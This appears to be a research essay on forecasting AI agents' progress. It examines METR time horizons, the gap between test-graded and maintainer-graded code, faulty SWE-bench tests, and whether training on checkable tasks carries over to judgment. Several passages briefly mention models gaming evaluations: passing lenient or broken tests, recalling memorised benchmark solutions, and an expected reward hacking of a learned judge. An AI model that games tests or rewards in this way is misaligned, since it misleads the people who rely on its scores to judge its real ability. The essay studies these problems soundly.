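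The recent speed-up may also be narrower than the long-run trend. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. AI companies have targeted these fields, where answers are easy to check automatically. Epoch AI cautioned that progress on harder-to-check work may not have sped up in the same way. If it hasn't, a forecaster who applies the latest doubling time to that work will expect progress too soon, even if the older, slower trend did carry over.

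### Where human time predicts little

A time horizon is meaningful only if agents fail more often on longer tasks. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of 1,400 freelance programming jobs with more than $1 million in real payments, casts some doubt on whether they do. According to METR's January note, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's pay and a model's success rate. Pay should be a reasonable guide to the hours an engineer needs, and the note's author, who had helped lead the original study, did not know why it didn't predict success. Freelance pay may not reflect hours well, or the longer jobs in this benchmark may not be much harder for agents.

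The second explanation would be a problem for the whole method, because when task length has little effect on success, small gains in success rate produce large jumps in the horizon. If the slope is 0.6 logits per doubling of task length, raising the success rate from 50% to 55% at a given length increases the horizon by about 26%. If the slope is only 0.1, the same improvement makes the horizon four times as long.

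Fithian and his co-author, Drew Nguyen, cite two other cases. METR found a low correlation between human time and AI success on video tasks, and an April 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues found that human time was a weak predictor of AI success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. So for much office work, there may be no steady relationship between the two from which to calculate a horizon.

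On METR's software tasks, how long a task takes humans predicts AI success well overall, but difficulty for AI barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Fithian and Nguyen found this exception using *item-response theory*, a set of methods from educational testing that estimates a question's difficulty from who gets it right.

They also gave each AI an ability score in abstract units. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost exactly, and more closely than the horizons they had recalculated themselves. METR's trend line may therefore track the growth of software ability well, even where its hours and minutes are unreliable.

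This is reassuring about whether progress is continuing, but forecasting when agents will do a month's work also requires knowing how difficulty rises with task length. Fithian and Nguyen saw no reason to assume that it will keep rising at the same rate beyond 30 hours, the limit of the tasks they studied. If month-long tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than week-long ones, agents could progress from week-long to month-long tasks very quickly. If they are much more difficult, the horizon could stall at a week or two even as ability kept rising as before.

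### How far the trend can be extended

A single model's horizon is sensitive to choices that have little to do with its ability. In a March 2026 modelling note, METR tested several of these choices on Claude Opus 4.6, the leading model at the time, which had a horizon of about 12 hours.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Leave out tasks that are publicly available | 7 hours 11 minutes |
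| Pretend the model passed every task under 15 minutes | 9 hours |
| Treat no task as longer than 8 hours | 10% to 15% shorter for recent models |
| Use another reasonable curve | Up to 35% shorter for recent models |

The second row looks odd because better results give a shorter horizon. A strong model's failures on a few very easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, which moves its midpoint towards longer tasks. Removing those failures makes the curve steeper and moves the midpoint back.

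Anthropic told METR it had not trained Opus 4.6 on the public tasks, though the first row might suggest that it had. Most of the difference came from a few machine-learning problems on which the model did unusually well. METR thought the choice of tasks was the largest source of uncertainty, often enough to double or halve a horizon.

When ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty in how long tasks take humans, the confidence intervals around models' time horizons widened by 14%, but the doubling time hardly changed.

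Witkin argued that errors in measured task lengths could change the trend's slope as well as its level. Short tasks take roughly the same time whoever does them, but specialists might finish long tasks much faster than METR's contractors did. The longest tasks would then be shorter than measured, and horizons would have grown more slowly than the trend shows. ErnestScribbler worried that METR gave its hardest tasks to stronger people, which would bias the trend in the opposite direction, but this has not been tested.

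In its January note, METR responded to such concerns by arguing that its tasks range in length by a factor of about 10,000, so errors that grow with length would not change the doubling time much. That range is 13.3 doublings. If the longest tasks really took a fifth of the recorded time, and the error grew steadily with length, the range would shrink by 2.3 doublings. A seven-month doubling time would become about eight and a half months, which is noticeably longer, but the trend would remain.

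The estimate of recent growth is less certain, because the same kind of error matters more over a shorter range. A rise from 2 to 40 hours is only 4.3 doublings. If the longest tasks take half as long as METR thinks, there is one fewer doubling, and the doubling time rises from 3.6 months to 4.7. As of January, METR had measured human times for very few of its longest tasks, and Tom Cunningham, a METR researcher, had warned that it could therefore be misjudging the acceleration in 2025.

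The growth rate also depends on how the horizon is defined. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines a model's horizon as the length of the longest tasks on which it is more reliable than METR's human testers, who also failed more often as tasks got longer. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the usual 50% horizon over the same period.

A difference this large can arise if agents' success falls faster with task length than people's does. Suppose people's log-odds of success fall by 0.4 each time a task's length doubles, and an agent's by 0.6. If the agent improves by 0.6 logits on every task, its 50% horizon doubles once, but the task length at which its curve crosses the human curve increases by 0.6 / (0.6 − 0.4), or three doublings. The faster trend is somewhat uncertain, though, because Kwa and colleagues thought many of the human failures came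 from a payment scheme that encouraged people to guess or give up early.

Even with one definition and perfect human times, past data would not determine the future trend. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss fitted four reasonable models to METR's January 2026 data. The models fit about equally well but gave very different forecasts. Kwa and colleagues had similarly thought it essentially impossible to predict whether or when a plateau would come, because the data showed no sign of levelling off.

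### What automatic scoring leaves out

Nearly all these benchmarks use a program or an answer key to determine whether the agent succeeded. Kwa and colleagues acknowledged that this restricts the form a solution can take and tends to leave out tasks that are open-ended or call for value judgments. Even if a task in METR's suite had half of the 16 messy features, a program could still mark it right or wrong. The six pull requests were an exception, but were too few to show a trend.

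Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* pointed out that real tasks are also bundled together and hard to separate. Adding more messy features to a benchmark wouldn't fully solve this as long as each task still had to produce something a program could score.

Automatic scoring also makes it easier for AI companies to train on similar work, because any task a program can grade can become a training exercise, as METR observed in its January note. To avoid overestimating performance on real work, benchmark designers would have to make tasks more realistic than the companies' training exercises, which is difficult. When METR had people judge agents' work as a whole instead of scoring it with a program, performance dropped substantially.

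## The same work graded by tests and by people

Scores can drop when people rather than programs grade the work, either because people apply a higher standard or because the work they grade is harder. Comparing benchmark scores with results from office work can't separate these causes, since the tasks, the instructions and the standard all change. METR separated them by grading the same work twice. An agent writes code, a program runs the project's tests on it, and a person then grades it *holistically*, asking whether it is usable as delivered. Because the code is the same both times, any difference in the scores comes from the grading.

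Forecasters need this comparison to convert test scores into acceptance rates. In the earlier example, colleagues accepted 60% of the work that passed the tests and 5% of the work that failed, but those numbers were made up. METR has measured both rates for open-source code.

### Eighteen issues from two projects

METR's *Research Update* of August 2025 used 18 issues (reported bugs or requested features) from two open-source projects, 15 from the JavaScript library stdlib and three from Hypothesis, a testing tool for Python. The projects' maintainers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours per issue, with an average of 1.3 hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the issues in a simple agent setup, without seeing the tests that the human developer had written for the original solution. In several runs the agent found the human solution online, and METR excluded these.

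The agent's code passed all the tests 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 points. That roughly fits the one-hour horizon METR had measured for the model. METR's staff then reviewed one attempt at each of 15 issues. None of the attempts was ready to merge, including the four that had passed every test.

| Defect | Attempts that passed the tests (4) | Attempts that failed the tests (11) |
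|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 1 | 11 |
| Too few tests of its own | 4 | 10 |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 3 | 8 of the 9 that needed any |
| Formatting, style-check or typing errors | 3 | 8 |
| Other problems with code quality | 2 | 7 |

Every attempt had at least three of these five defects. In this small sample, defects outside the core function were about as common in code that passed the tests as in code that failed them, so test results were of little use in judging the rest of the work.

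One of the issues asked for a function that cuts up text without splitting an emoji in half. METR judged the agent's version functionally identical to the human one. But the agent didn't use a counting function already in the library, added unnecessary checks, and didn't provide adequate tests and documentation. METR estimated that a person could fix these problems in 15 minutes.

METR's staff, rather than the maintainers, guessed very roughly that repairing an attempt would take 42 minutes on average, or 26 minutes if it had passed the tests. An average issue takes 1.3 hours, so if these guesses are about right, the agent saved a little under half of that time even though it scored zero. Pass-or-fail holistic grading can therefore understate how useful an agent is to someone willing to finish the job.

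The zero also comes from very few attempts. If reviewers accepted half of all code that passes its tests, they would still reject four attempts in a row about 6% of the time. Both projects are also large and mature, with stricter documentation and formatting rules than much software needs.

### What maintainers would merge

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) repeated the comparison on a larger scale, with project maintainers as reviewers. Four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 pull requests (PRs) written by AI agents for 95 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. The agents used five models, the oldest from mid-2024 and the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. The maintainers either accepted each pull request or requested changes and gave a reason. METR didn't tell them who or what had written the code, and asked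 them to overlook missing tests, the most common defect in the 2025 study's test-passing code.

Maintainers also reject people's work, so METR mixed in 47 human solutions that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR treated 68% as the score perfectly good code would get and divided the agents' results by it, so a model with 34% of its code accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%.

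Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the code that passed the tests. The models' acceptance rates averaged 24 percentage points below their test scores, or 35 points without the adjustment. The maintainers also looked at failed attempts at 27 issues and would have accepted an attempt at only one of them. For this kind of code, the made-up 60% should be nearer 50%, and the made-up 5% was about right.

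The adjustment is imprecise because the baseline comes from only 47 human solutions. The true baseline could plausibly be between 55% and 81%, which would turn an acceptance rate of 34% into an adjusted score of between 42% and 62%. METR left this uncertainty out of its error bars. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human solutions, which would have raised the baseline and lowered the agents' adjusted scores.

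Some rejected code had bugs that the tests missed, some broke other parts of the project, and some only fell short of the project's quality standards. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude Opus 4 got hardly more code accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its attempts failed only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on quality. GPT-5, which came out between Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5, was substantially weaker on quality than Anthropic's models. A forecaster who converts test scores into acceptance rates therefore has to consider who trained the model as well as when it came out.

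### Whether the gap is growing

Acceptance rates rose more slowly than test scores, by 9.6 percentage points a year (standard error 5.5). A gap measured in percentage points can widen even when rate transfer holds, so this difference does not by itself rule out rate transfer.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed the tests on 30 of the 95 issues, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 15 months later, passed on 63. Suppose maintainers accepted half of the older model's passing code. The table shows two possible outcomes for the newer model. In the first, maintainers again accept half of the passing code. In the second, the share of all 95 issues on which they accept the code stays the same number of logits below the test pass rate as it was for the older model. Rate transfer requires the second outcome if success falls equally steeply with task length under both kinds of grading.

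| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Growth of the gap per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the tests | 32% | 66% | |
| Accepted, if maintainers always take half | 16% | 33% | 14 points |
| Accepted, if rate transfer holds | 16% | 44% | 5 points |

METR's 9.6 points is about one standard error from each of these, so it fits both, though they lead to very different futures. If maintainers went on accepting half of the code that passes, no agent could get more than half of its code accepted, even with a perfect test score. Its 50% horizon under review would stall at tasks so short that it almost always passed their tests, a plateau like the one Ord expects. Rate transfer requires maintainers to accept a growing share of passing code, about two-thirds for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

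METR itself called the evidence on the trend weak. Among models that set a record when they came out, the difference in growth between test scores and acceptance shrank to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. Acceptance fell further behind test scores in Sphinx and pytest but seemed to catch up in scikit-learn.

METR also converted both sets of results into time horizons:

| Model | 50% horizon, graded by tests | 50% horizon, graded by maintainers | Approximate ratio |
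|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes | 2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes | 6 |

The ratio rises across the first four models and then falls by two-thirds between GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out less than two months apart. Differences between developers could easily hide a trend in so few models. The horizon estimates are also uncertain, because SWE-bench Verified has a narrow range of task lengths and METR had to extrapolate beyond it. The confidence interval for the difference in doubling times ran from −158 to +2 months.

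### Clearer instructions and a second attempt

Agents in these studies had one attempt, while human contributors usually revise their code after a review. For this reason, METR did not claim the models were incapable of passing review. It thought better prompts could fix many of the problems with quality and project standards.

The 2025 study gives some reason to doubt that instructions alone would have been enough for models at the time. METR's prompt told the agent to run any style checks the project had and search the project for context, yet 11 of the 15 attempts had formatting, style-check or typing errors. METR had also read all 18 issues and believed none depended on private knowledge.

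Agents get more guidance in FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition that tests whether a maintainer would merge an agent's code. The prompts include each project's guidelines on testing, formatting and style (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). Claude Opus 4.8, the best model at the benchmark's launch in June 2026, still scored 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks and 51.8% on all 150.

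One task asked for a new function to print all of a program's warnings. When a warning ran over several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 printed the first line with the new function and sent the rest straight to the error output. Users would see the same text. But if someone later changed the function to send warnings elsewhere, only the first line of each of these warnings would move. The maintainer counted this as a reason to reject the code. A test of what the program does now can't catch this kind of fault, and the agent could have avoided it only by thinking about the people who would change the code later.

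None of these studies measured how much a round of comments would help, so the horizon ratio depends on what an employer counts as success. If a developer reviews every change anyway, an attempt that needs 15 minutes of repairs may be good enough, and the ratio will be smaller. An agent meant to work alone for a week, building on its own work each day, would have no reviewer to ask for those repairs.

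### When the tests are wrong

The comparison also assumes that failing a test means the code was bad. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or instructions of 59.4%. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. In one case, they required a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the instructions. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the instructions.

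Faulty tests like these make agents look worse than they are, so correcting them could also raise the acceptance rate, but not by enough to close METR's gap. About 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, are faulty. Suppose an agent had solved all of them correctly, the tests had failed it every time, and maintainers would have accepted half of those solutions, as they did with code that passed. Correcting the tests would then raise its acceptance rate by 8 points, a third of the 24-point gap. METR's own check suggests a smaller correction, since its maintainers would have accepted a failed attempt on only one issue in 27, though METR did not pick those attempts at random.

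Other faults make agents look better than they are. Every leading model OpenAI examined had seen part of the benchmark in training, since each could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem's wording for some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the instructions alone. In its reasoning on one of them, it recalled the release notes of the software it was repairing.

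OpenAI at first recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after a second audit from which it estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Some tests were too strict, and others checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass. Solving only the sound tasks would give a score of at most about 70%, so a model that scored 80.3% must also have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Part of the rapid rise may therefore reflect lucky guesses, remembered solutions or lenient tests. Such errors can distort the growth rate, which forecasters otherwise trust more than the level.

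### Benchmarks built on human standards

Some benchmarks have graded work by expert standards from the start. They cover more kinds of work than METR's two studies, but they can't isolate the effect of the grading method because nobody has scored the same deliverables with automatic tests.

In OpenAI's GDPval, experts in various occupations write tasks from their own field, and graders compare AI models' work with a professional's without knowing which is which. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes GDPval's early results as showing that AI models were near parity with people on tasks common to many professions, such as writing, searching the web and administration.

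Their own benchmark gave a very different result at about the same time. The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 projects that freelancers had already completed, in fields such as architecture, game development, product design and video. The projects had taken a median of 11.5 hours and an average of 28.9, and the typical price was $200. Graders see the client's brief, the freelancer's work and the AI's work, and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as the work they had commissioned. The graders agreed more than 94% of the time. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, or about six.

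People graded both benchmarks holistically, so human grading doesn't by itself produce low scores. The projects in the Remote Labor Index were often long and visual, and an agent had to deliver all the files a client needed. METR had found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on visual computer use than on software. A forecaster who attributed the whole difference between a coding benchmark and the 2.5% to human judgment would be overlooking the change in the work itself.

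Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists for each project. They found that a design could satisfy every item and still fall below professional standards, so they asked graders for an overall verdict instead. For FrontierCode, by contrast, more than 20 maintainers spent over 40 hours on each task, turning their judgment into written criteria that programs and a language model apply. For example, a program checks that an agent's own tests are meaningful by running them on the original faulty code, where they should fail. Maintainers also tested the criteria by trying to pass with deliberately bad solutions and by writing valid but unusual ones to see whether they would be wrongly rejected.

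Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) has larger tasks and more reasons to refuse a merge than the first version. It also checks whether agents are thorough, for example whether an agent that fixes a bug in one place looks for the same bug elsewhere.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
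| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

Two weeks later Claude Fable 5.2 reached 49.1%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). These scores include partial credit for quality once a solution meets all the essential criteria, so they aren't the share of code a maintainer would merge.

SWE-2 scored higher than Grok 4.7 on the old version of the benchmark but lower on the new one. SWE-2's score fell 26 points between versions, while Claude Opus 5.5's fell only 9. The surrogacy assumption therefore fails even between two versions of the same benchmark, and a single conversion factor for all models would be wrong for many of them.

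Partial credit also makes results from real office work hard to interpret. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gave models real tasks from Epoch AI, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and held them to the same standards as Epoch's staff. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the criteria on average, whereas an earlier attempt to automate one researcher's job had failed on every task. But meeting 65% of the criteria could mean that about two-thirds of the work was ready to use, or that every piece needed fixing. In METR's maintainer study, even the human solutions averaged 90% of the way to a mergeable change, but the maintainers accepted only 68% of them.

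### From a grading gap to a delay

METR put the horizon ratio for Claude Sonnet 4.5 at roughly seven, using unrounded figures. If that ratio stays constant and horizons double every 3.6 months, the delay is about ten months.

Part of the sevenfold gap may come from the maintainers' strictness. METR doesn't mention adjusting for this in its description of the horizon calculation. Without an adjustment, an agent whose work was always as good as a person's would get only 68% of it accepted, so it would have to match human quality about 74% of the time to get half its work accepted. At the earlier slope of 0.6 logits per doubling, requiring 74% instead of 50% makes the horizon about three times shorter. The difference between tests and maintainers would then account for a ratio of only about two, and a delay of about four months. Redwood Research's author had guessed a similar ratio, two to three,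 for internal tasks at AI companies.

Either delay is short compared with the disagreements between timeline forecasters, but both apply to small repairs in well-kept projects. The human solutions in METR's sample changed about 17 lines of code on average. Code quality faults do little harm in a change that small, but over a project of several months they can accumulate until the code is hard to work on. The ratio could therefore grow with task length, but these studies included no long tasks to test this.

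Expert grading also works only when an expert can judge the result soon after seeing it. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that involved dealing with other people, and work such as search-engine optimisation, where the client has to wait to see whether it succeeded. A maintainer can likewise judge a pull request on the day it arrives. The graded work is hard for a program to check but fairly easy for the right person, so a ratio of two or seven is weak evidence about work whose value even experts find difficult to judge.

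## Training on checkable tasks, and tests of judgment

A program that can grade an agent on a benchmark can also grade it during training. AI companies have relied heavily on program-graded training since late 2024, and the time horizons METR measures have grown fastest over the same period. If this training mostly improves skills that programs can grade, the gap between agents' performance on benchmarks and on open-ended work will widen. If it also makes models better at planning and at noticing their own mistakes, the gap may stay the same.

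### How the training works

*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* trains a model by rewarding outputs that pass an automatic check. Developers give a pretrained model a problem with a checkable answer, such as a maths question or a faulty program that comes with tests. The model makes several attempts, and a program gives each one a reward, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The training software then adjusts the model's weights to make text like the successful attempts more likely and text like the failed ones less likely. It repeats this over many thousands of problems.

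The Chinese company DeepSeek described a widely used version in its 2025 report *DeepSeek-R1*. The software compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same problem:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If two of eight attempts pass, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each successful attempt gets an advantage of 1.73 and each failed one gets −0.58. If all eight pass or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing, so developers need problems that the model solves only some of the time. This training raised one DeepSeek model's success rate on an American maths contest from 15.6% to 71%, without first training it on worked solutions.

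The method depends on cheap grading. A program can check a million attempts at a maths problem for very little money. But an expert needs about 5 to 15 minutes to rate a short critique of a philosophical argument, according to *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026). At ten minutes each, a million ratings would take one person 83 years of full-time work. If a task's outcome is known only after a year, the developers will probably have replaced the model before the first rewards arrive.

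The effect of training may also depend on what the model could already do. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared trained models with the models they started from. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but when both had many attempts, the original models solved more of the problems at least once. Training seemed mainly to make models more reliable at finding solutions they could already reach. This fits the Redwood Research author's guess that good judgment comes mostly from pretraining, though the experiments used open models from 2025, and companies have since trained on far more problems.

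### Paying for what can be measured

*Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, a 1991 paper by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, gives economists a standard model of what happens when an employer can measure only part of a job. In one example, a teacher's pay depends on pupils' test scores. The tests measure basic skills, so the teacher may spend less time on curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure.

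In a simple version with two tasks, the employer can measure only the first. The employee chooses how much effort to put into each, t₁ and t₂, at a personal cost C(t₁, t₂), and would do some of both without a bonus. When a bonus makes the employee work harder on the first task, effort on the second changes by

dt₂/dt₁ = −C₁₂ / C₂₂

C₁₂ is how much harder the next bit of effort on the unmeasured task becomes when the employee does more of the measured task, and C₂₂ is how much harder it becomes when the employee does more of the unmeasured task itself. If C₂₂ is 1 and C₁₂ is 0.5, each extra unit of effort that a bonus draws to the measured task takes half a unit away from the unmeasured one. If C₁₂ is −0.5 instead, the two tasks help each other, and each extra unit adds half a unit to the unmeasured task.

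The best bonus depends on the same ratio. If the employer can measure the first task exactly, it should pay

bonus per unit = B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂ / C₂₂

where B₁ and B₂ are what a unit of effort on each task is worth to the employer. If both are worth 1, the best bonus is 0.5 when the tasks compete and 1.5 when they help each other. So the theory doesn't always predict neglect. It predicts neglect when the tasks compete.

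The comparison with training doesn't explain why coding and judgment would compete. A teacher has limited hours, but a model has no fixed stock of effort to divide between the two skills. Holmström and Milgrom take an agent's abilities as given, whereas training changes what the model can do, and the same change to its weights can improve both skills. The model also doesn't choose its effort with the reward in mind, at least in the way a teacher can plan lessons around a bonus. Training can damage a skill it never tests, but more often the skill may just improve slowly.

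The theory fits AI companies better than it fits their models. A company has limited computing power and research staff, and it can show quick gains by using them on tasks that can be scored automatically. Work on coding and work on judgment would then compete for those resources, even if training a model on either one also improved it at the other.

### Experiments on carry-over

There are good reasons to expect some carry-over. Repairing a large program and writing a market report both require forming a plan, keeping track of what has been tried and giving up on approaches that aren't working. During training, DeepSeek saw its model start writing longer solutions and revisiting earlier steps, although the reward covered only the final answer and its format.

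*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 20 open models trained to reason. Most of those that did well in maths failed to carry their gains over to other fields. The researchers then trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B, on maths alone, using two methods. Copies trained by reinforcement learning generalised well to areas such as scientific questions, coding and planning, while copies trained to imitate worked solutions often lost general abilities. The training method can therefore matter as much as the subject, and reinforcement learning did better than a simple reading of the multitask model would lead one to expect.

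How well training carries over also depends on the field. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) compiled 92,000 checkable problems in six fields for *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from a Cross-Domain Perspective*. Maths, coding and science improved easily when the model trained on other fields. Logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables improved substantially only when the model trained on them directly. The researchers attributed this to pretraining, in which models had seen a lot of maths, code and science and much less of the other three.

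Most of the tests in these two studies had answers that a program could check, so the studies are good evidence that training carries over from one checkable field to another. That is a smaller step than going from maths to choosing a research project. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (Bhaskar, Ye and Chen, 2025) looked at more open-ended requests, such as outlining an essay or planning meals, and found that training with verifiable rewards carried over only to a limited extent.

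Bhaskar and colleagues got better results by changing the reward. They had models reason before answering ordinary requests, and used scores from a second model, trained on people's preferences, as the reward. Across 40 training runs on small models, this beat the usual method of training on preferences by 3 to 7 points on three tests of conversation, and by 1 to 3 points on other tests, including creative writing. But other language models graded the conversation tests, so part of the gain could come from learning to write answers that such graders score highly.

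Another approach is to break expert judgment into a checklist. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal, Wang and colleagues wrote a list of criteria for each medical or scientific question and had a language model check answers against it. A model trained with the best version of this method scored roughly 30% higher on a medical benchmark than one trained with a language model's overall mark for each answer. That benchmark also grades by checklist, which may favour the method. Checklists can also leave out what matters, as Mazeika and colleagues found with freelance projects.

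### A judge trained on philosophy

If a model could learn to judge as experts do, developers would need the experts only once. In the 2026 experiment *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, researchers trained Qwen 3.6-27B, a fairly small open model, to predict experts' ratings. The ratings came from LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), a collection in which experts rate critiques of arguments on subjects such as ethics and AI safety. The researchers tested the model on critiques it had not seen, measuring how often it ranked two critiques of the same argument in the wrong order and counting bigger mistakes more heavily.

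A short training run closed about half the gap between the small model and Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model. In a longer run on one portion of the data, the small model's error fell from 0.111 to 0.053. That run used only 262 critiques, which an expert could rate in about 44 hours at ten minutes each. A developer could then use the judge to grade a million attempts, so the 83 years of expert work may not be a serious obstacle.

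Much of the improvement came from recognising very bad critiques. Before training, the small model gave a score of at least 0.9 out of 1 to 29% of the worst critiques written by AI models and 10% of the worst written by people. After training, it gave no critique in either group a score that high. It may have learned to distrust the fluent, confident style of AI writing, but the improvement remained when the researchers had the critiques reworded, so it did not depend on exact wording.

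The researchers have not yet used the judge to train another model to reason better, and they expect reward hacking to be a major problem when someone does. A model that makes a million attempts to get a high score will find errors in the judge that the 262 ratings didn't correct. A model can exploit a faulty software test in the same way. But a programmer can usually demonstrate that the test is wrong, while showing that the judge's score for a philosophical argument is wrong requires persuading other experts.

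The same project also provides weak evidence that reasoning has started to help with judgment. When Cooper and colleagues tested models from 2025, letting them reason at length didn't usually improve their ratings. In the 2026 experiment, reasoning before rating lowered Claude Opus 4.8's error by 23%, from 0.065 to 0.050, but lowered the small Qwen model's by only 8%. These tests were small and differed in method, so they don't establish a trend, but the size of Opus 4.8's improvement suggests that reasoning learned largely on maths and code is of some use in philosophy.

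### Where progress sped up

If training on checkable tasks made models better at everything, progress should have accelerated in many fields at about the same time. Epoch AI looked for an acceleration on four measures and found one on three: its own index of general capability, METR's time horizon, and an index of maths benchmarks. Two straight lines fitted the data best, one for ordinary models and one for *reasoning models*, which write out long chains of reasoning before answering. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary models.

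All three are concentrated in programming and maths, so Epoch AI warned that the speed-up may not be general. It also pointed out that companies had made several changes within the same few months, including using more reinforcement learning and letting models use more computing power to answer each question. The timing alone can't show how much of the speed-up came from training.

The fourth measure, based on WeirdML's machine-learning problems, showed no acceleration. A program scores WeirdML too, so this result is hard to explain by a simple division between checkable and uncheckable work. Models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use tools, and Epoch AI suggested that companies hadn't trained much for those conditions. Carry-over may depend on how closely a task resembles the training exercises, whether or not a program can grade it. But Epoch AI had only about a year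 of results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed an acceleration.

Even on checkable software tasks, more training has not always lengthened time horizons as much as some people expected. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had thought much larger training runs might bring an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5 came out that month with a horizon of a little over two hours. He estimated that horizons were doubling every 135 days in 2025, faster than every 185 days in 2024, but without any very large jumps.

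The faster pace may also be temporary. *METR Time Horizons*, an early 2026 analysis, predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of spending on computing power. A company that uses 1% of its computing power for this training can increase it tenfold quite easily, but one that uses half can't. METR's doubling time was still only 3.6 months in November, so the slowdown had not begun by then.

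A temporary speed-up could still cause a lasting error in a forecast. Suppose the benchmark horizon doubles every 3.6 months for two years while the horizon on open-ended work doubles every 7.2 months, and that both then double every 7.2 months. A horizon ratio of 32 would grow to about 320 over the two years and then stay there. Rate transfer would hold from then on, but the horizon on open-ended work would remain five years behind the benchmark horizon.

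### METR's tests of judgment

METR tested judgment directly in its November 2026 update. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues describe capabilities relevant to AI research as "getting harder to measure" in their title.

Designing an evaluation is realistic research work for METR. The designer has to decide what is worth measuring, think of ways a model could score well without having the ability being tested, and keep the cost reasonable. No program can check whether a design does this well, but METR's researchers can judge it because they design evaluations for a living and would use the result.

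Newsroom America, summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, wrote that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Faisal similarly wrote that none was good enough for METR to use. Both also reported that METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, while models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar".

These statements seem to conflict, and neither account defines the bar. Both could be true if a design could meet the bar without being useful to METR, for example because it was sound but not worth building. Alternatively, the rating may have been an overall impression of a model whose designs each had a serious flaw. Either way, the designs improved noticeably in a year, but METR's staff still had none they wanted to use.

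Neither account gives a score for human-designed evaluations, which would make the zero easier to interpret. Researchers reject many of their colleagues' ideas too, just as the software maintainers in METR's earlier study turned down about a third of the human solutions. A run of rejected AI designs would be much less striking if METR's staff would use only one in ten designs from a competent colleague than if they would use nine in ten.

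The human comparison is clearer on the philosophy task, where the models did worse than people. The test was probably LMCA, which METR had used in September. It was one of the five tasks on which METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release.

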